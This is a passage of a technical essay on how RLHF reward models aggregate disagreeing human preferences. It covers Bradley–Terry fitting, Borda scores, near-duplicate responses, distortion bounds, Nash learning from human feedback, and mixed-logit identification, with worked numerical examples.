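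The advantage of the K-wise likelihood also depends on the model being right. Suppose a developer has unlimited full rankings from population A. Splitting them into pairs gives a, b and c equal scores, which correctly predicts that a beats b half the time. The K-wise likelihood is highest when b is about 1.41 times as strong as a and c. With those strengths, the model predicts that a beats b only 41% of the time and that 41% of people would choose b first, although nobody ranks b first. Khetan and Oh's weights make the prediction for a over b even worse, at 33%.

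With the same annotators, the reward model can thus rate the compromise response, b, as equal to the others if the developer splits the rankings into pairs, better than the others if the developer fits the rankings whole, or hopeless if the developer asks only for the best response. Only the split version is right about b against each rival, and even that version overstates b's share of first choices, putting it at a third.

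Scores that are accurate on average don't guarantee a good language model either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always giving the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. A response that few people have compared can get a high score by luck. They propose lowering the scores of rarely compared responses by a margin for uncertainty. They see this as a theoretical reason for the penalty that OpenAI used to keep the trained model close to the original.

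### How near-copies turn a majority into a minority

When a question has more than two responses, some may be near-copies, like the red bus and the blue bus. Xu and colleagues give the example of guesses at someone's favourite pet, where "cat" and "feline" are near-copies and "dog" is the alternative.

They then show how near-copies can reverse the preference that a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. People choose among three responses, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses split the 60%, so each gets 30% of the picks, while the third gets 40%. To fit these shares, the reward model scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write the kind of response that the minority prefers.

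With one response of each kind, the picks split 60–40 and the scores come out in the right order. Full rankings of the three responses would also get the order right. The predicted chance that a popular response beats the other kind depends on how the developer uses the answers:

| Data and method | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Picks from three | 43% |
| Full rankings, K-wise likelihood | 67% |
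| Full rankings, split into all pairs | 60% |
| True figure | 60% |

The language model being trained often writes the responses for the questions, which makes the problem worse. A model that already tends to write the popular kind will fill the questions with similar responses that split the picks. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for when the majority loses. If the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each question shows four responses, the reward model scores the other kind higher unless more than about 66% of people prefer the popular one. With pairs, the threshold is always 50%. With larger sets, it rises as the model writes more of the popular kind, so a developer who improves the model and then uses it to write the next round of questions would increase the risk.

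In the team's simulations, a 60% majority preferred one kind of text, and the starting model produced that kind 80% of the time. After training on enough pairs, the model consistently produced the popular kind, but with larger choice sets it consistently produced the other kind. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

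They also tried it with real language models and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added information. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was told to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. In each of 800 training questions, the annotators chose from either one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both formats, they picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time.

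A reward model trained on the pairs predicted the preferred response in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs. One trained on the sets of four was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, because the GPT-4 responses split the picks. When three GPT-4 responses share 70% of the picks, each gets about 23%, against 30% for the brief GPT-3.5 response, so the fitted scores imply that the GPT-3.5 response beats each of them 56% of the time.

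This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a reward model of practical size, but weaker evidence about how often it does harm, since the experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers chose the three-to-one mix. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by balancing the questions. For some of their final evaluations, Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators two samples from each of the two models they were comparing. If each model's samples had been interchangeable and 60% of people had preferred one model, its two samples would have got 30% each and the other two 20% each, which preserves the correct 3-to-2 odds. Balancing is harder when the near-copies come from a single model and nobody has labelled them as near-copies.

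Even with pairwise questions, some training methods are affected by how many responses of each kind are possible. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the range of preferences in the population, scores each response by the log-probability the model gives it. Suppose there are ten possible responses of a popular kind and 100 of another kind, and 60% of people prefer the popular one whenever the two kinds are compared. The method makes each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each of the others. But the others are ten times as numerous, so the model writes the popular kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one.

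### What developers ask for, and what it costs

Pairs remain the usual input to a reward model even when annotators see more than two responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a common practice of asking annotators to rank several responses and then reusing the rankings as pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe two-way choices as a frequent format and Bradley–Terry as the de facto standard for learning from them. Ordinary work also produces choices from longer lists. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one or writes a new one. The agent's choice can then serve as training data, though near-copies among the suggestions cause problems here too.

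A ranking gives more information per response read than separate comparisons do. An annotator who ranks nine equally good responses reads nine texts and provides as much information as 11 or 12 independent comparisons. Those comparisons could require reading up to 24 texts if every pair were new. But a long ranking is harder to do well. Zhu and colleagues cite Saaty and Ozdemir's 2003 recommendation to compare no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that. Khetan and Oh cite crowdsourcing evidence that people work more efficiently when they compare items in batches than when they rank everything or choose the top item.

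*RLHF Deciphered* notes that annotators can spend a long time on a single pair if the two responses are nearly the same. It also reports that annotators took about three times as long to describe in their own words what was good or bad about a response as they did to give a preference.

ResponseRank tries to learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction, without asking annotators for anything extra. A pairwise answer gives only the direction of a preference, but we could use its strength to infer other preferences. If someone strongly prefers a to c and only slightly prefers a to b, we can infer that they prefer b to c. Asking people how strong their preferences are takes more effort and is hard to do reliably, so the method relies on indirect signals such as response time, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong.

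The method first groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, so that it never compares a quick annotator's response times with a slow one's. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest, which gives a ranking of comparisons instead of responses. If an annotator preferred response 1 to response 2 after 1.2 seconds, and response 3 to response 4 after 2.3 seconds, the first comparison ranks above the second.

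ResponseRank fits a Plackett–Luce model to this ranking. Each comparison's score is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, so the model learns to make the difference larger where the annotator decided faster. The method also adds an artificial last item with a fixed score of zero. Without it, only the relative sizes of the differences would matter, and the model could fit the ranking while scoring every rejected response above the preferred one. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can include comparisons without response times.

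In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so the gain came from the timing. Real response times may be less informative because they also depend on how long and difficult the texts are, though grouping comparisons by such features can help.

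The method groups each annotator's comparisons together when sorting them, but the reward model still learns one set of scores for everyone. If half the annotators strongly prefer detailed answers and the other half strongly prefer terse ones, their fast decisions pull the same score difference in opposite directions.

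## From 2023: what a reward model trained on pairs represents when people differ

When annotators disagree, often no single set of scores can match their comparisons, so training produces a compromise. Since 2023, researchers have worked out what that compromise is and how else a developer could use the same data.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of a theory of how people choose. Their conditional preference distribution gives, for each pair of responses that annotators compared, the probability that the first one wins. If a random member of the population makes each comparison, these are the pair probabilities of ν.

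Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to these probabilities. If the true probability for a pair is p and the model's is q, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)),

and training minimizes the average distance, weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. The model therefore fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for every pair compared, the odds that one response beats the other equal the ratio of their strengths. Drawing the winner and the loser independently from two separate pools guarantees this. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners' pool to its share of the losers' pool. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can create such pools themselves, for example by using one language model to write "good" responses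 and another to write "bad" ones. An exact fit to such data is not evidence that people agree, because the pairs may not have been compared by anyone.

Real disagreement can make the closest model a poor one. Suppose 51% of annotators hold a≻b≻c and 49% hold b≻c≻a. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 51% | 33% |
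| a beats c | 51% | 69% |
| b beats c | 100% | 82% |

The reward model scores b highest and predicts that it beats a two times in three, although a narrowly wins that contest.

### Why the scores follow Borda

An item's Borda score is its average probability of beating another item. In the example, a scores (0.51 + 0.51)/2 = 0.51, b scores (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745 and c scores (0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245. So b ranks highest, although a has the most first choices and beats both b and c by a majority.

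Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

At the best fit of a Bradley–Terry model, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise a small change to the response's score would improve the fit. For b, the fitted probabilities of 67% and 82% average 74.5%, which is its Borda score. A response with a higher fitted score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so fitted scores and Borda scores must rank the responses in the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual win rates to Zermelo, who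 assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true.

Their survey also gives a version in which some responses come up more often than others, as long as both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same pool. The Borda score then becomes the chance of beating a random draw from that pool, so the pool's makeup can determine which response comes first. In the example, b comes first if c makes up more than 2% of the pool, and a comes first if c makes up less. Everyone prefers b to c, so each comparison with c improves b's average. If the language model writes many paraphrases of c, b can overtake a even though nobody's opinion of either has changed.

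Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much groups of respondents liked each answer option and calculated the Borda order for different pools. Changing the pool could change the order for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the pool's probability between options was enough to change the order. The data were utilities estimated from survey answers, not comparisons of AI responses, so the 20% is only a rough guide to how often reward models have this problem.

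Borda scores also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% who hold a≻b≻c reported a≻c≻b instead, b's score would fall to 0.49, c's would rise to 0.50, and a, their favourite, would win with 0.51.

Still, choosing b in the original example is easy to defend, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 49% of people like a least. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and the usual complaint is that it rewards blandness. Both descriptions fit an example from Shirali and colleagues, in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium has the lowest average utility, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but it beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons and so has the highest Borda score.

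Developers can change the rule by processing the data differently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual answers about a pair with the majority's answer before training. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, and would rank response *a* first in the example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a method by Hollender and Kraiczy that instead reweights the comparisons so that the scores agree with the majorities.

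### Average utility is not identified

A developer may want the response that gives people the most utility on average. Suppose that 30% of people favour a by 4 units of utility and 70% favour b by 1, and that each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. On average, a is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But the first group picks a 98% of the time and the second picks b 73% of the time, so b wins 51.7% of comparisons.

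Very different populations can produce nearly the same result:

| Population | Average advantage of a | Comparisons that b wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30% favour a by 4, 70% favour b by 1 | 0.5 | 51.7% |
| Everyone favours b by 0.07 | −0.07 | 51.7% |
| 30% favour a by 40, 70% favour b by 1 | 11.3 | 51.2% |

If each person gives one anonymous answer, no amount of data can distinguish the first two populations, even though they disagree about which response is better. The minority's preference is ten times as strong in the third population as in the first, but b's win rate is only half a percentage point lower, because people who already pick a 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often.

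Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons cannot in general identify even the order of the average utilities. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of how people's utilities affect their choices. The 2023 paper illustrates the harm with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

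Under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions vary much more about the grants than about other content.

Full rankings don't solve the problem because they show the direction of preferences but not their strength, just as pairwise answers do. If a person's rankings vary over time, an analyst can estimate strengths from how often the order changes, but only by assuming a model of the noise. Even then, the estimates are in units of that person's noise. A person who always picks option a might care intensely, or might have a mild preference and very steady judgment. Comparing strengths between people therefore requires an assumption about how noisy each person's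 judgments are.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticizes earlier attempts to add intensity to training for taking the intensities from reward models trained on comparisons. It proposes asking people how much they would pay for one response over another. This collects new information, but willingness to pay also depends on income, so the answers could again undercount the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

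Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without asking annotators new questions. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. They tested it on a data set in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%, but was useless at judging helpfulness. One version of the new method ranked the harmful response above the safe one for 32% of jailbreaks when it used average scores, but for only 13% when it used the bottom end of each response's distribution, and its accuracy on helpfulness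 stayed at 66%.

The method clearly found something useful, but its distributions may not show how widely people's opinions vary. Its formula treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the kind most training methods use can recover the variance of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons. Linking just two answers from each annotator makes it possible to estimate that variance.

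They also show how a developer could learn the average utilities exactly, by putting each question to a panel with one member of every type of user and keeping only the unanimous answers. Under Bradley–Terry, each member's odds of picking a over b are the exponential of their utility difference. The odds that a unanimous panel picks a over b are the product of the members' odds, so they depend only on the sum of the differences. For a panel of ten with the preferences in the 30/70 example, the sum is 3 × 4 − 7 × 1 = 5, so unanimous panels would choose a by 148 to 1.

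But this panel would be unanimous on only about one question in 10,000. With more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy has to discard every disagreement. As a more practical alternative, the team suggests a separate reward model for each type, which requires knowing each person's type.

### How much average utility a method can lose

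Since no method can always find the best response, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half of the achievable utility, even with unlimited data.

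In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). A larger β means that people's choices follow their utilities more reliably. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses ties. For β = 5, suppose that about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority picks a almost every time, and the majority rejects it 62% of the time. These rates balance, so a ties with each of the other responses, which also tie with one another. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of each of the others. The data would look the same if the minority favored a different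 response instead of a, so a developer can only guess which response has the highest average utility.

The lowest possible distortion and the maximum that Gölz and colleagues prove for Borda both grow with β:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven maximum for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
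| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices lead to a worse guarantee because the comparisons then contain little information about the strength of preferences. When people nearly always pick the response they like more, a strong preference and a weak one produce almost the same answers.

The Borda column applies when the language model is free to write any response. If the model can drift only so far from the original model, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In the team's example, nearly all comparisons that involve a or b are against a third response, c, so the scores of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. But the original model almost never writes c, and the limit on drift keeps the trained model from writing it either, so in effect the trained model has to choose between a and b. The scores can put these two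 in the wrong order because annotators hardly ever compared them directly. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, the distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed β.

Leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena users enter a prompt and vote on responses from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend heavily on which models are paired. They also note that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

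All these figures are worst cases. Distortion also requires a common scale of utility, and using the same β for everyone means assuming that their choices are equally noisy.

### The sign estimator

With a stronger assumption about the population, comparisons can identify the order of the average utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) first explains why ordinary training gets this order wrong. When utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the reward model learns a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people who would nearly always give the same answer to the same pair get the least weight. In the 30/70 example, the answers of someone who favours b by 1 have a variance of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, eleven times that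 of someone who favours a by 4.

The sign estimator counts how many comparisons the scores put in the right order and ignores the size of the score differences. The scores it chooses therefore agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. The three researchers prove that the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that any pattern of departures is as common as its exact opposite. Under symmetry, two responses with the same average utility tie, and raising the average of either one gives it a majority.

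Normally distributed tastes satisfy this assumption, but the 30/70 population doesn't, and there the sign estimator picks b, as ordinary training does. A majority cycle in the comparisons would show that symmetry is false, because average utilities cannot form a cycle. This check is impossible with only two responses, since they cannot form a cycle.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people calibrated to real users, without requiring symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error, and the share of comparisons on which the reward model disagreed with the population fell from 12% to 8%. Convergence can also be slow. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

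### Which collective decisions each form supports

A developer may decide not to aim for average utility at all and to use a voting rule instead. The form of the data then determines which rules are available. Plurality chooses the item with the most first choices. The single transferable vote repeatedly removes the item with the fewest first choices and recounts. If the answers all come from the same ν, unlimited data support these decisions:

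| Decision | Full rankings | Choices from every subset | Choices from the full set only | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Single transferable vote | yes | yes | no | no |
| Borda | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Majority contests | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Highest average utility | no | no | no | no |

Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove a much stronger result about plurality. Suppose an organizer can learn exactly how the population ranks any set of candidates, as long as the set leaves out at least one. The organizer still can't always identify the plurality winner, and in the worst case can do no better than pick a candidate at random. The same is true of the single transferable vote.

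For three candidates, their proof uses population A from the canteen, where half the staff hold a≻b≻c and half hold c≻b≻a. Swapping a and b in every ranking leaves all the pairs tied, but now b has half the first choices and a has none. With four dishes, the same construction gives:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| a≻b≻c≻d | 1/8 |
| a≻b≻d≻c | 1/8 |
| c≻b≻a≻d | 1/4 |
| d≻b≻a≻c | 1/4 |
| c≻d≻a≻b | 1/8 |
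| d≻c≻a≻b | 1/8 |

Here a quarter of the staff rank a first and nobody ranks b first. Swapping a and b reverses this, but the staff's rankings of any three dishes stay the same. If a canteen never offers all four dishes together, its managers could collect complete rankings of every set of three and still not know which of a and b is somebody's favourite.

Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz also determine which positional rules an organizer can compute from rankings of t candidates. A positional rule gives points for each place in the ranking, and it is computable if and only if those points are a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the place number. For pairs, t is 2, so the points must fall by the same amount from each place to the next, as they do under Borda. Rankings of three also allow quadratic rules, such as 9, 4, 1 and 0 points for four candidates. Plurality gives four candidates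 1, 0, 0 and 0 points, which no quadratic can match, so it needs rankings of all four.

Borda appears so often in reward modelling partly because it is the only positional rule that can be computed from pairwise comparisons, apart from its reverse and a rule that ties every candidate.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose dropping the single score and using the pair probabilities directly. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. The language model then learns a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the one that a random person prefers wins. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

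If some response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that response. If majority preferences form a cycle with no such winner, it randomizes among responses. Suppose *a* beats *b* 65% of the time, *b* beats *c* 65% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 60% of the time. Response *a* has the highest Borda score, 0.525, so standard RLHF without a drift penalty would always give *a*, although 60% of people prefer *c* to it. The Nash policy gives *a* and *c* 37.5% of the time each and *b* 25% of the time, and no single response beats this mixture more than half the time.

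Munos and colleagues give two more arguments for this approach. A preference model can represent cycles, which no set of scores can. It also learns each pair's probability separately, so its predictions depend little on which pairs annotators happened to compare, whereas a reward model's scores depend on the whole pool. The second argument is weaker with finite data, because the preference model still has to generalize to pairs that nobody compared.

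In practice, the language model generates one response, a mixture of its current and original versions generates another, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game has exactly one equilibrium under RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Gölz and colleagues also argue that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on drift and however developers choose the pairs. This is because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, which limits how much worse it can be than that policy.

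The guarantee doesn't make Nash learning right in every case. In the 30/70 example it always gives b. If we rescale the utilities so that the largest is 1, β becomes 4, and the average utility is 0.3 for a and 0.175 for b. The loss is a factor of 1.7, which is within the limit of 2.07 but still substantial. In the example where 51% hold a≻b≻c and 49% hold b≻c≻a, Nash learning always gives a, which the 49% rank last, although nobody ranks the Borda winner b last.

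A policy can also meet a guarantee for the whole population and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, since a developer can train a policy for each, but a user may belong to several groups and can receive only one policy. Their algorithm combines the policies of all the user's groups and updates them after that user's single comparison. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

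The algorithm was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards.

### Responses in proportion to first choices

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, RLHF and Nash learning both produce it every time, leaving the minority no share, unless a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't determine those shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate.

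The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit. If 51% of people rank a≻b≻c and 49% rank b≻c≻a, the limits are 51% for a, 49% for b and zero for c. Because the limits add up to 100%, each must equal the true share of people who rank that response first, so the policy gives each response exactly that probability.

When the limits add up to more than 100%, the method spreads the responses too widely. In population A, the limit is 50% for every item, so each gets a third of the responses. Half the population ranks a first and the other half ranks c first, so each group gets two-thirds of its proportional share. The limits for any two items add up to at most 100%, so with M items every group gets at least 2/M of its share. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairs can guarantee more.

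The team proves that no method can both guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share and always give a response that beats all others by a majority. They therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the policy from proportionality towards majority support. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version gave every group at least 49% of its share, and people preferred its recommendations to random ones 60% of the time. People preferred the recommendations of RLHF and Nash learning to random ones more often, 78% and 77% of the time, but both methods left at least one group with nothing. In a test with a language model and about 52,000 prompts, the trade-off was less clear, partly because another language model had to classify the responses by group.

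The method also reduces what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up 20% of the population can never push its favourite above 60% of the responses, however it ranks the other options, while under Borda or Nash learning a small group can sometimes secure every response. But the method counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second is not guaranteed any share. In population A, b gets a third of the responses only because the pairwise data cannot rule out that some people rank it first.

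## From 2012: which questions let a model recover how people differ

Borda scores, Nash learning and proportional methods each produce a single policy for a population whose make-up the developer doesn't know. A developer who knew how tastes vary could train a separate model for each group, or at least see which group loses from a compromise. In 2012 economists proved that choices can reveal the whole distribution of tastes if the options have known features and each question offers at least three options.

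### Tastes for features

The mixed logit, the model with car lovers and bus lovers, often describes each option by measurable features, such as a curry's heat and price. Each person has a weight for each feature, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. Economists write β for a person's list of weights. (Gölz and colleagues use the same letter for how reliably people choose.) To get an option's utility, we multiply each feature by the person's weight for it, sum the results and add Gumbel noise. Each person's choices therefore follow Luce's formula. The unknown is f, the distribution of β across people. Knowing f lets us compute the preference distribution ν for any options with known features.

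Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices determine f without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, a paper on language models that appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, restate the theorem with four conditions:

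- Each question offers at least three options.
- The features vary over a range around zero, so some questions offer options that are nearly alike.
- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- The averages of higher and higher powers of the weights don't grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.

A case with one feature shows why such a result is possible. Suppose a question offers one response with a small amount x of extra detail and two responses with none. The share of people who pick the detailed response is the average of exp(βx)/(exp(βx) + 2) over the population. For small x this equals

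1/3 + (2/9)·E[β]·x + (1/27)·E[β²]·x² − (1/81)·E[β³]·x³ + …,

where E means the average over people. By varying x, the analyst can read the average weight from the slope of this curve, the average squared weight from its curvature, and so on. Every power of β appears in the series, and under the fourth condition these averages determine f.

With only one plain response to compete against, the share is

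1/2 + (1/4)·E[β]·x − (1/48)·E[β³]·x³ + …

No even powers remain, so E[β²], which measures how strong people's tastes are regardless of direction, does not affect the answers to pairwise questions.

### Opposite tastes look like indifference

Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple example of differences that pairwise comparisons can't detect. Half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If the first half picks one response over another 88% of the time, the second half picks it 12% of the time, and the average is 50%. The average is 50% for every pair of responses and every β, including a β of zero, when nobody cares about any of the features.

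Suppose now that people choose among a long, a medium and a short response, with one unit of detail between neighbours:

| Weight on detail | Any pair | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| +2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| +4 for half, −4 for half | 50% | 49% | 2% | 49% |

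The first row is population B from the canteen. As tastes get stronger, the population approaches A. The share of the medium response shows how strong the tastes are.

One triple isn't enough to recover f, however. If 72% of people were indifferent and 14% were at each of +4 and −4, the medium response would also get 24%, as in the second row. With responses half as far apart, the medium response would get 27% in that mixed population and 31% in the population at ±1. The theorem requires features to vary so that the analyst can make such comparisons.

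Pairwise comparisons can also fail when the opposing groups are unequal in size. If 70% of people have weights β and 30% have −β, their pairwise answers match those of a population in which 40% have β and 60% are indifferent. In general, pairwise answers reveal only how much more common each taste is than its opposite. They would be enough if the developer knew that nobody held the opposite taste, for instance because everyone prefers correct answers and people differ only in how much they care. A developer can't assume this about preferences for detail, tone or political slant.

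### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues propose an algorithm, EM-DPO, for using answers from people with different tastes. It combines direct preference optimization (DPO) with expectation–maximization, a standard method for data from hidden groups. The developer chooses how many types of people to assume and makes one copy of the language model for each type. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

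1. For each annotator, it estimates the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's estimated share of the population times the probability that the type's model gives to all of the annotator's answers.
2. It sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities and retrains each copy on everyone's answers, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to that type.

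Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and the first type's model gives each of one annotator's answers a probability of 80%, while the second type's model gives it 40%. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 2/3 after one answer and 8/9 after three. With only one answer per person, the algorithm can confidently assign hardly anyone to a type, though it may still be able to learn what the types are like.

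The team tested this harder case with simulated personalities. The data set has 990 short phrases, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Personality 1 has weights of 3, 2 and −2.5 on three of the traits, personality 2 has exactly the opposite weights, and personality 3 has a weight of 2 on each of the other two traits. They make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the users. Each user picks the phrase that suits them best from either two or three, once. For each personality, the researchers took the best-suited model and measured how often it favoured the phrase that this personality preferred:

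| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, picks from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Picks from three gave higher accuracy than pairs for the two opposite personalities, 1 and 2, as the theory predicts, but pairs gave higher accuracy for personality 3. This is probably because the pairwise answers of personalities 1 and 2 cancel out, so a model can learn only personality 3's taste from pairs. Ordinary DPO was even more accurate for personality 3. Picks from three did better than pairs for all three personalities on the other measure, the margin by which a model favours preferred phrases.

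I would expect triples to do somewhat better even if everyone had the same tastes, because

 a pick from three equally good options carries as much information as 1.33 pairwise comparisons. The differences are also small for the size of the test. If each figure rests on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about three percentage points, so the gap for personality 3 could easily be chance and the gap for personality 2 isn't conclusive either. And with triples the models still fell far short of those trained on known types.

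Theory also suggests that progress would be slow. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that in the mixed logit, some quantities are identified only irregularly, so the usual rule that four times as much data halves the error doesn't hold for them. One such quantity is the share of people whose weight lies below a given level, for example the share of annotators who dislike detail.

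### Why Fishburn's example still stands

Fishburn's two populations make the same choices from every subset of four dishes. Picks from three can still reveal everything about people's tastes if the analyst assumes that features connect the choices from one menu to those from another, and that the noise has a known distribution, which lets the analyst infer weights from choice shares.

In population D, people who like hot curry also like hot soup, while in E they like mild soup. Everyone prefers curry to soup, so the two never compete and the choices can't show how tastes in curry and soup are related. Rice orders would reveal the difference if the canteen served hot curry, hot soup and plain rice, and people cared only about heat. Say each person has a weight of +2 or −2 for heat in curry and the same or the opposite weight for heat in soup. If the weights match, as in D, half the staff dislike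 both hot dishes and rice gets 42.5% of the orders. If they are opposite, as in E, everyone likes one of the hot dishes and rice gets 11.7%.

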